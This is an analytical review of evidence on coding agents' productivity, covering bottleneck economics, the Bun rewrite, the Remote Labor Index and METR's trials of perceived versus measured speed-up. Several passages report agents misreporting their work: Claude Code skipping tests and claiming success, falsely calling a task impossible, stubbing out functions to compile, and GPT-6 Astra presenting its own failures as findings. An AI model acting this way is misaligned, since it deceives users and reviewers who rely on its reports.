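Demirer and colleagues use an economic model to explain why so little of the extra code reaches a release. In the model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. For example, producing merged code requires both pull requests and a reviewer's attention.

The result depends on how easily one of these inputs can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Otherwise identical pens from two brands have a very high elasticity. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software, which is much closer to that of the shoes.

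A simplified version with one stage, in which both inputs count equally, shows what this means. Let *A* be the amount of work arriving from the previous stage and *H* the amount of human effort, with both equal to 1 before the agent arrives. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is:

final output = 1 ÷ ∛(½ × 1/*A*³ + ½ × 1/*H*³)

If an agent multiplies the arriving work by 2.8, which matches the 180% rise in commits, and human effort stays the same, final output rises by 24%. In this case, 1/*A*³ is about 0.046 and 1/*H*³ is 1. Their average is 0.523, the cube root of that is 0.806, and 1 divided by 0.806 is 1.24.

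| Work arriving from the previous stage | Human effort | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.47 |

Almost all of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. After that, even an unlimited supply of code adds very little, because people can't process it. But if people also get through 20% more work, the gain almost doubles, from 24% to 47%. A modest improvement in review could therefore be worth more than a much faster coding agent.

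The paper's own model has several stages and gives the arriving work a weight of three-quarters instead of a half. More of the gain therefore gets through each stage, but code passes through five stages between writing and release, and each one reduces the gain. Applying the formula five times with these weights, unlimited code raises releases by only about 9.5%. Autocomplete, which more than tripled the lines of code, raised releases by 10%.

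Agents working alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, more than the model allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues infer that these agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

The exact limits deserve little confidence. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and they chose its two main numbers to fit five results for a tool from 2022. Small changes to the elasticity also change the limits a lot. In the simplified version, unlimited code raises output by 26% if the elasticity is 0.25, 100% if it is 0.5, and 700% if it is 0.75.

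The model also keeps human effort fixed, whereas the firms in Chen and Stratton's study moved people from coding to review. If developers can spend the hours an agent saves them on clearing the review queue, the limit should be less strict than the table suggests. It will still apply if only a few people know the code well enough to review it.

### Weak points in the evidence

Neither study assigned AI tools at random, so some of the measured gains may have other causes. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to two products without AI. They found that subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, came with a lasting rise of about 23%. Docker may have caused some of that rise, but some probably occurred because people adopt tools when they have a lot to do.

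*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, gives a much lower estimate. It trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. That is a tenth of the 36% that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the Demirer figure is the average gain among people who adopted a tool, with extra weight given to those who had been doing little.

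The size of the gain in code is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that the gain shrinks from one stage to the next is stronger. A busy period for adopters should have raised both their commits and their releases, so it wouldn't easily explain why commits rose five times as much as releases. The gain also shrank for the two products without AI, though much less, so a little of the decline may come from how the stages are counted.

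The bigger difficulty is that releases and issues are poor measures of value. A team that publishes a release every month will still publish 12 a year even if agents let it put twice as many useful features into each one. In Apple's store, a brilliant app and a useless one each count as one new app.

Counting resolved issues also has the opposite problem. In the example of the 40-hour week, the developer finished five core tasks both with and without the agent. If the developer never entered the side tasks in the tracking system, the company would record much more code but no more resolved issues, which is roughly what Chen and Stratton found in August. If the developer created an issue for each side task, the company would record three times as many resolved issues for a 10% gain in value.

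The results could reflect both which tasks people choose and how long their colleagues take to review the work. Longer reviews are direct evidence of a bottleneck, but people may also be choosing low-value tasks. The two problems can reinforce each other, since ten side tasks produce ten more pull requests, which delay the review of core tasks.

Some of the benefit may also arrive too late for the studies to observe. Demirer and colleagues followed developers for about 30 weeks after adoption, and releases rose gradually instead of jumping at the start. New apps had only three months to find users. A project that an agent helped to start in autumn 2025 might reach its first release a year later and become popular a year after that. The higher estimate in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper is consistent with finished work lagging behind code, but doesn't prove it.

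### Whether better models loosen the limit

Demirer and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving towards the later stages as the tools improve. Autocomplete helps only with writing code. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, which suggests they save people some of the work of assembling a pull request. The researchers expect AI to deal with more of the human bottlenecks as it improves, according to MIT Sloan's article about the study, *AI boosts worker productivity*.

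The study can't show how far this has gone by late 2026, because its data ends in March 2026 and covers agent users who adopted their tools in 2025. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and much stronger models have followed. But unless the later stages speed up too, extra commits only add to the work waiting at those stages.

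The November version of Chen and Stratton's paper gives a rough estimate of how much the speed of review affects software output. In its simulation of the next five years, as Woodruff describes it, output rises by 58% and then levels off if review keeps its current pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Forecasts like these depend heavily on the model behind them, but the gap is large enough to suggest that companies have a strong reason to automate review.

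Agents have already started reviewing code. In the same data, 79% of firms had adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing. Blahunka's overnight system left review and merging entirely to agents. This could shrink the review queue quickly if the agents' reviews are reliable, but if they aren't, a company could lose the check on quality that human reviewers provide.

Better models may do less to improve the choice of tasks, and could make it harder to judge a week's value by how it feels. Suppose the side tasks in the earlier example fall from 30 minutes to 15, while the core tasks still take seven hours. The developer can now fit in 20 side tasks and finish, in one week, work that would have taken 120 hours without an agent. The developer feels three times as fast, but the week's value has risen by at most 20%, and by less if the developer did the most valuable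 side tasks first. The value would rise much more if the agent also sped up the core tasks and the developer had more of them to do.

For people who work alone, the slow part that remains may be deciding what is worth making. In the LessWrong discussion of the Jevons paradox, another user described vibe-coding a few games and finding that editing the levels was now the slow part. After the user vibe-coded a level editor, the slow part was thinking of good ideas for levels.

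## The view that the progress is mostly real

Some developers who use coding agents heavily think a week that feels productive usually is productive. They blame disappointing sessions on old models, poor habits and the ordinary waste of trying things out. Their best evidence is software that other people use, or results that others can check.

### A month of work on a production system

The founder of iximiuz Labs, a website with tutorials and practice virtual machines, added about 50,000 lines of code to the site in a month, apparently January 2026. The existing 100,000 lines had taken three years. Claude Code wrote most of the new code, and the founder, who has programmed professionally for more than 15 years, checked all of it.

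The old average was about 2,800 lines a month, so the founder seemed to be working 18 times as fast. That exaggerates the gain. The founder had also spent months on other work, which lowered the old average, and says Claude Code copies and pastes code instead of reusing it, which raises the new line count. The founder's estimates for individual tasks are more informative.

| Task | Time with an agent | Estimated time by hand | Speed-up |
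|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the site to Google's cloud storage | About a day | A week | 5 times |
| Build a profile page for authors and a dashboard for editing it | Two days | At least a week | At least 2.5 times |
| Give five catalogue pages the same new layout as a sixth | 30 minutes | A day | 16 times |

The last task went fastest because the founder had already spent a day getting the first page right. The founder says agents can be 10 to 100 times as fast when the developer knows exactly what to do and how.

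The author profiles needed much more supervision. Claude Code's first version was about 2,000 lines long and technically worked. The founder read it and found about a dozen problems, including a security hole that could have let authors put malicious code in their profile links. Claude Code had also failed to make authors' nicknames unique, skipped the tests for that requirement, and claimed success. When the founder sent it a long description of all the problems, it fixed almost none properly. It did very well once the founder took the problems one at a time and explained exactly what to do.

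The agent made the opposite mistake with the cloud storage. The founder wanted to store encrypted data and had thorough tests for it, but Claude Code gave up after half an hour and reported that the task was impossible. ChatGPT agreed, and Codex also failed. The founder had never used Google's system but suspected it could be done. The next day, they asked Claude Code to build a simpler version without encryption, then to add encryption, which took only a few small changes. If the founder had believed the first report, they would have dropped a feature that needed only another hour of work.

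The founder delivered working features but doesn't say how many people use them. The profile page was also a long-standing wish, like many of the to-dos that Collinsworth later decided had never mattered much.

The extra code will need upkeep, too. Willison (2026) quotes James Shore's argument that a team that doubles its output also doubles its maintenance work, unless the agent makes each piece of code easier to maintain. The iximiuz codebase grew by half in a month. But its founder finds that agents make tests and clean-ups practical, and that they are excellent at investigating bugs they can reproduce, so some of the upkeep has become easier.

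### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version by hand in a year, in the programming language Zig. By 2026 his team was repeatedly fixing crashes and memory leaks. Many came from code that never freed memory, freed it twice, or used it after freeing it. The language Rust prevents most such mistakes, but translating the whole program into it would have meant a year without improvements for users.

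In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days that May. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 copies working at once. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert common patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He read the guide, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the run, he read the agents' output for problems and changed their instructions when something went wrong, instead of correcting the code by hand.

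At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. Sumner writes of this stage that "Absolutely none of it worked yet". About 16,000 compiler errors remained, though anyone judging by activity would have thought the project was nearly finished. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

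The team had written Bun's tests in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, rather than in Zig. Sumner could therefore run the same tests on the old program and the new one to measure how much work remained. On Linux, the test suite had more than 60,000 tests and about 1.4 million individual checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on every system, after confirming that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

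Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison checked this from outside Anthropic by searching the installed program and finding the names of 563 Rust source files. Sumner says Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed", which is a good result for a rewrite. The new version also fixes 128 bugs. When Sumner built the same project 2,000 times in a row, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609.

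Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers a year by hand. But he also says the team would never have done it, and would have kept fixing the bugs one by one. That estimate therefore overstates the project's value. The team gained a more reliable program and less of the upkeep that worries Shore.

The rewrite broke 19 things that the tests didn't catch, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a line of code looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust leaves that kind of line out of the version that users receive. So the feature failed for some users even though it worked for developers testing the program.

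Critics also found a problem that ordinary tests can miss. According to a bug report quoted in *Rust on My Bun*, an online discussion of the rewrite, the code failed basic checks with Miri, a tool that looks for unsafe operations in Rust. Sumner says the team now runs Miri on a growing part of the code. As of 19 July, two months after the team merged the code, Bun's own users could get the new version only as a preview, not in a regular release.

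### A proof that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI newsletter, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the day after its release.

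Once people have confirmed that the file states the right theorem, a confident summary or an excited user can't make the proof look more complete than it is. The amount of code doesn't matter either. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed a 76,000-line version of the proof, less than half a percent of the original length.

Most projects can't have a checker like this, because nobody can write down in Lean what makes a dashboard pleasant to use or a flashcard schedule effective.

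### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that no program can easily grade. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. Scale, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of professional work and $200.

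The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce everything the client ordered. People then compare the result with a paid professional's work. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. An agent that finishes nine of ten subtasks gets no credit if they judge the result to be worse than the professional's.

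| When | Best agent's score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| About eight months later (Claude Fable 5) | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 41.3% | 99 |

The first two figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the third from Anthropic. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

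Part of the rise to 15.8% came from a better setup. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that acted as a demanding client. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tended to overrate their own work. Someone who types a short request and accepts the first answer will probably get worse results.

The index also gives an unusually direct measure of how much work only looks good. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects (about 43), while people accepted 6.3% (about 15), so people rejected at least 28 projects that the judge accepted.

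A score of 41.3% is strong evidence that agents can finish valuable work, including work that is hard to check. But nearly six projects in ten fall short of the professional's standard, and the user has to work out which ones. A client had also wanted each of these projects enough to pay for it, while someone using an agent on their own idea in their spare time has no such evidence that it is worth building.

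### Old tools, prototypes and practice

People who hold this view argue that much of the less flattering evidence is about tools that hardly anyone would choose now. Anthropic's trial of learning used GPT-4o, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixteenfold since October 2025. Newer experiments have their own problems, such as developers dropping out of METR's 2026 follow-up study of working speed.

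This is a good reply to anyone who uses 2025 results to argue that agents can't do a job, but a weaker one to the finding that commits rose sharply while releases rose only about 30%. A stronger model doesn't by itself give people more time to review code or better ideas about what to build.

Current models also struggle with some work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested agents on tasks that employees do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader could easily have felt that the research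 was advancing.

The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that the newest models didn't meet the standard for employees either. Models have improved somewhat, though. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

Defenders also argue that exploration has value that counts of releases don't measure. Maganti threw away his January code, but in a passage that Willison quotes, he says he works much better with a concrete prototype than by "endlessly thinking about designs in my head". Sumner began the Bun rewrite as a week-long test that he didn't expect to work. If it had failed, his team would have gone back to its plan of stricter rules for the Zig code, and would have had a better reason for choosing it.

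In both cases, the prototype helped someone make a decision. The abandoned projects that Collinsworth describes are harder to defend, since he says he learned almost nothing from them. A developer can call almost any unused tool an experiment afterwards, so the argument is most convincing when they can name the question that the prototype helped answer.

Learning to use an agent well also takes time. The iximiuz founder had used AI for coding since the early days of autocomplete, and credits practice for knowing which tasks to delegate and how large to make them. This could help explain why the gains in Demirer and colleagues' data grew gradually. But some of what people learn may soon be out of date. In January, the founder doubted that a broad description of a feature would ever be enough for an agent working on a complex production system, and models have improved a lot since then.

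A harsher reply is that people who got little from agents used them badly. Maganti and the iximiuz founder both seem to have been using Claude Code in the same month. Maganti left almost all the design to the agent and had to start again, while the founder read every change and kept the code. Maganti's second attempt, in which he made the decisions himself, went much better. The two projects were very different, but how people use an agent evidently matters a great deal.

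Someone could use this reply to explain away any failure if the only sign of good use is a good result. The founder's cloud storage task was clear and had fast tests and an experienced developer in charge, but the agents still wasted most of a day. The reply also doesn't support the claim that the feeling of progress is broadly right. Maganti's weeks of poor designs felt productive at the time, so he couldn't tell from the feeling that he was using the agent badly.

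### Which projects people hear about

Developers have more reason to write about a project that succeeded than about one they abandoned. Suppose 100 people try an ambitious rewrite and 20 succeed. If half of the successes and 5% of the failures lead to a blog post, readers will find ten posts about successes and four about failures. They might conclude that about 70% of such projects work, when the true figure is 20%.

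Companies that sell agents also choose which results to promote. Anthropic had an obvious interest in promoting the Bun rewrite, since it owns Bun and sells the model that did the work. But the rewritten program works regardless of why Anthropic promoted it. The rewrite is good evidence that one engineer with agents can now complete such a project, but not of how often engineers who try will succeed.

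The Remote Labor Index avoids most of this problem because it uses projects chosen in advance and counts the failures. It is therefore better evidence for the optimistic view than even a large collection of success stories, though it doesn't include projects people invent for themselves.

### Clear checks and expert users

The people with the best results don't claim that anyone can get them. The iximiuz founder, who dismisses most claims about fully autonomous agents, still had to spot the security hole and know which design to ask for. Sumner had written the original Bun and had more than a million checks to run against the new version.

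The newest evaluations also show the clearest gains on tasks whose results can be checked. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. When METR gave the earlier Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and misjudged which information mattered most. An agent that makes these mistakes can do a lot of work and report it accurately, but answer a question the user didn't need answered. An expert might notice this early, but a user who relies on the agent to explain the problem may have no reason to doubt that the work is going well.

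## Whether developers can judge their own gains

Developers who use an agent know roughly how long a task took, but they have to estimate how long it would have taken without one. The founder of iximiuz Labs, for example, thought that connecting the site to Google's cloud storage by hand would have taken a week. Nobody can check that estimate because the job was never done that way.

An experiment can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI. METR ran such a trial in the first half of 2025. Its speed result is now out of date, but the trial still matters because the developers also estimated how much AI had helped them. In May 2026, METR knew of no other field experiment that had measured the gain from AI and also asked the same people to estimate it.

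### A trial with 246 real tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway.

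Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none if they didn't expect it to help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For every task, developers submitted the finished work for the project's normal review and reported how much time they had spent, including on changes the reviewer asked for. The tasks took about two hours on average.

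The developers chose the tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't influence which tasks they took on. That makes the result easier to interpret than a rise in commits or lines of code.

The coin flips gave 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by using each developer's forecast as a measure of difficulty:

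log(time taken) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The estimate for *b* was about 0.174, and *e* to that power is 1.19, so a task took 19% longer with AI than an equally hard task without it. The table applies this to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
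| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured time | 119 minutes |

### How wrong the developers were

The perception gap is the difference between the speed gain people believe they had and the one an experiment measures. In this trial it was 39 percentage points, because the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%.

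The measured figure draws on the times of all 246 tasks. The developers' own estimate comes from a single question in a survey at the end, which asked how many times faster AI had made them. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast, 0.5 meant half as fast, and 1.25 meant 20% less time. Becker and colleagues averaged the answers, giving more weight to developers who had completed more tasks.

The developers therefore never judged their gain on individual tasks afterwards. Some may also have relied on fairly old memories, since the exit interviews took place up to six weeks after their last task.

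The slowdown is uncertain. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% more time. Even if AI added only 2%, the developers' belief was off by 22 percentage points, so the trial is better evidence that these developers overestimated their gains than that AI slowed them down.

Developers could use AI for weeks and still wrongly believe that it saves them time. Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand. Nothing in an ordinary working day contradicts this estimate, because nobody does the same task twice.

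The developers had some skill at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They also had some idea of where AI would help. The more time they expected it to save on a task, the less it slowed them down, and there was no slowdown on tasks where they expected to save at least a third. But they thought AI was saving time on many tasks where it was slowing them down.

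### What the recordings showed

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or mixed evidence on the other ten. Because the study had only 16 developers, they warn against relying much on any single reason.

Most developers recorded their screens. Reviewers went through 143 hours of video and labelled what the developer was doing about every ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings and those that didn't match the reported times, the researchers were left with 74 recordings totalling 84 hours.

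With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They also spent slightly more of their time idle.

The recordings best support the explanation that the AI was unreliable. Developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and Cursor's records show that they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and solved it by hand.

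Three of the other explanations rest mainly on surveys and the developers' notes: the developers already knew their projects very well, so they needed less help; the projects were large and complicated; and they depended on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line of code an older system still needed.

The last of the five is the developers' optimism. They were free to work without AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The perception gap may therefore have caused some of the slowdown.

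The recordings also helped rule out simpler explanations for the slowdown. Developers rarely used AI when they weren't supposed to, and they used it on most of the tasks where they could. The times they reported were also about right. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own times and 25% by the length of the videos.

None of this fully explains why the work felt faster. Waiting for the AI took up only about 4% of the time, though one developer said he spent his waits on Twitter. Some developers said the work took less effort with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Those who found the work easier may have mistaken that for working faster, but others noticed no difference in effort.

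Lack of practice may also explain the slowdown. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduced the experienced group's gain to about zero. In a reply that Willison quotes, a member of the study's team accepts that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, but doubts that any one factor explains the slowdown.

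### The follow-up trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, as more developers were beginning to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
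| Follow-up, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The estimate for the returning developers moved by 37 points, which would be a large improvement, but only ten of them came back, and both new intervals include no effect from AI. The new developers gained less, which is a little surprising because some of their projects were smaller and newer, and AI would probably help more on those. With intervals this wide, the difference could be due to chance.

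METR calls these results an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without.

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured speed gain |
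|---|---|
| Keen AI users declined to take part | Too low |
| Developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most | Too low |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, so people had less reason to accept working by hand | Too low |
| Some developers never finished their tasks without AI | Too low, if the unfinished tasks were the slow ones |
| Some worked on other things while agents ran | Could go either way |
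| The finished work differed in quality or in how many tests it had | Could go either way |

METR thinks the first two problems probably make its estimates a lower bound, and it treats the lower pay as another cause of both. The directions for the last three rows are inferences. For example, AI looks too slow if a developer counts all the time an agent was running, including time spent on another task. Counting only the minutes spent typing prompts could make it look too fast, because switching between tasks also takes time.

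A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't help with the other six, so all ten take 16 hours instead of 20, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven tasks take 13 hours instead of 14, a saving of 7%.

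The first trial may also have missed some of the work on which AI helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large new projects were also left out because they were hard to describe as self-contained tasks.

The argument that the follow-up underestimates the gain relies on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, but the first trial showed that they could be badly wrong about the size of a gain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analyzed the tasks in METR's data that developers had expected AI to make much faster. AI saved 12% on those, compared with 6% across all tasks. The largest estimated saving among 57 developers was 25%, though the highest of so many estimates is probably partly due to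 luck.

These figures suggest that developers could still tell where AI helped more, but that the gains weren't enormous even there. The figures can't show how much time AI would have saved on the tasks that developers held back, which were probably the most extreme.

### What people report about their own gains

Because trials had become so hard to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked one question about speed gain and three about value gain, such as how many months it would have taken to do equally valuable work without AI.

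The median speed gain was 3x, while the median value gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed gain to exceed the value gain, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not very valuable, and was surprised that the difference wasn't greater.

This distinction also explains part of the difference between surveys and trials. In the model in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the gain from AI is smallest on the tasks people would have done without it, larger in the value of their work, and largest on the tasks they choose once they have it. A developer who says that AI made this week's work three times as fast is usually thinking of the tasks they chose with AI. Their estimate can be accurate even if a trial on their old tasks would find a much smaller gain. In its first trial, however, METR asked the developers about the same tasks it had timed,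 so a change of tasks can't explain the gap between their estimates and the measured result.

The survey has several weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, though the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People who have thought a lot about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. The answers to two of the value questions should have roughly matched, but they didn't.

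METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. They may have remembered the perception gap and lowered their estimates, either to a more realistic level or too far. Their work may also be different, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff gave more realistic estimates because they knew about the gap. If so, people who know about the gap can partly correct for it, but the survey can't test this.

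METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold value gain on two or more questions.

| What METR concluded | People |
|---|---|
| Their public work showed that they had overstated the gain | 2 |
| Their claims about what agents could do seemed doubtful | 2 |
| Their agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, but this looked more like a gain in speed or quantity than in value | 1 |
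| There was too little information to judge | 2 |

None of the seven cases confirmed a tenfold value gain. But METR picked the most extreme answers, which were the most likely to contain mistakes, so the results don't show that someone who reported a 1.5-fold gain was exaggerating.

The respondents also estimated that in March 2025, midway through METR's first trial, AI was already raising the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. They were not the developers in that trial, and many did very different work, so their estimate could be right. Still, it is closer to what the trial's developers believed than to what METR measured.

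### Impressions and other evidence

A survey can also mislead if people answer a different question from the one asked, such as whether they like the tool. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a survey at the bank BNY Mellon in which 2,898 engineers answered at least one of two questions about GitHub Copilot. About 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

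Among the 2,754 engineers who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34, so variation in one answer statistically accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week. More than 100 reported saving over two hours a week but were neutral or dissatisfied.

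Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide even to how much time people think they are saving. The study has no independent measure of time saved, so it can't show whether the engineers' estimates were right, but it does suggest that they weren't simply reporting large savings because they liked the tool.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) looks across many studies and compares results based on developers' perceptions with results based on objective measures such as task times and pull request counts.

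| Type of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |

The remaining results were mixed. We would expect this pattern if developers tended to overrate their gains, but it could have other causes. The two rows come largely from different studies of different people, and some studies contributed several results, so Wittig and colleagues call their statistical test exploratory. Some survey questions also make it hard to report harm. A developer who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse.

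More than half of the objective results were also positive, so the review doesn't support the idea that developers only imagine the gains. But many of the objective measures count activity, such as pull requests, which can increase without developers finishing more work.

Developers may also fail to notice how their work has changed. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 users of JetBrains' code editors, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote much more code, but they also deleted much more and switched between tasks more often. In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, most reported being more productive but saw little change in how they edited code or switched tasks. Someone who remembers the code an agent wrote, but not the code they later deleted, could easily overestimate their progress. However, the logs and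 the survey cover different people, so they can't show that any particular developer was mistaken.

### When people's estimates were lower than the measure

People's own estimates of the time they save aren't always the highest. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January. A language model read summaries of the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR compared this with the time staff had actively spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

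The calculated speed gains ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR asked several staff members to estimate their own gains over a few days, and every estimate was lower than the gain calculated for that person.

In this case, the staff may have been closer to the truth. When METR checked the language model's time estimates against 34 human estimates, the model's were usually longer. The model also tended to count work as successful if the user left without complaining. METR regards the calculated gains as a soft upper limit. Epoch AI, which adapted the method to study work on Codex's own code, gives a similar warning because some of that code would have been too expensive to write without AI.

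METR's staff also knew about the perception gap, so other developers might be less cautious when estimating their own gains. Even an accurate estimate of the gain during time spent with Claude Code leaves out meetings and the rest of the day, so the overall gain is smaller unless AI speeds those up as much.

Another way to estimate gains without asking developers is to use the amount of code they produce. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up anything else. Under these assumptions, total research output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

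Kwa's central estimate is a little lower, at about 2.5 times, and others at METR disagree with it. A rough figure from METR's first trial is that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same job. If that is right, the estimate falls to around 2, and it would fall further if much of the new code is barely useful.

The model also assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. Kwa admits that they may write more code partly because it has become more fun. This is an important weakness, because researchers who overestimate how much agents help them will also spend too much time on work they can give to agents. The calculation therefore depends on researchers' impressions being reasonably accurate, even though it includes no survey of them.

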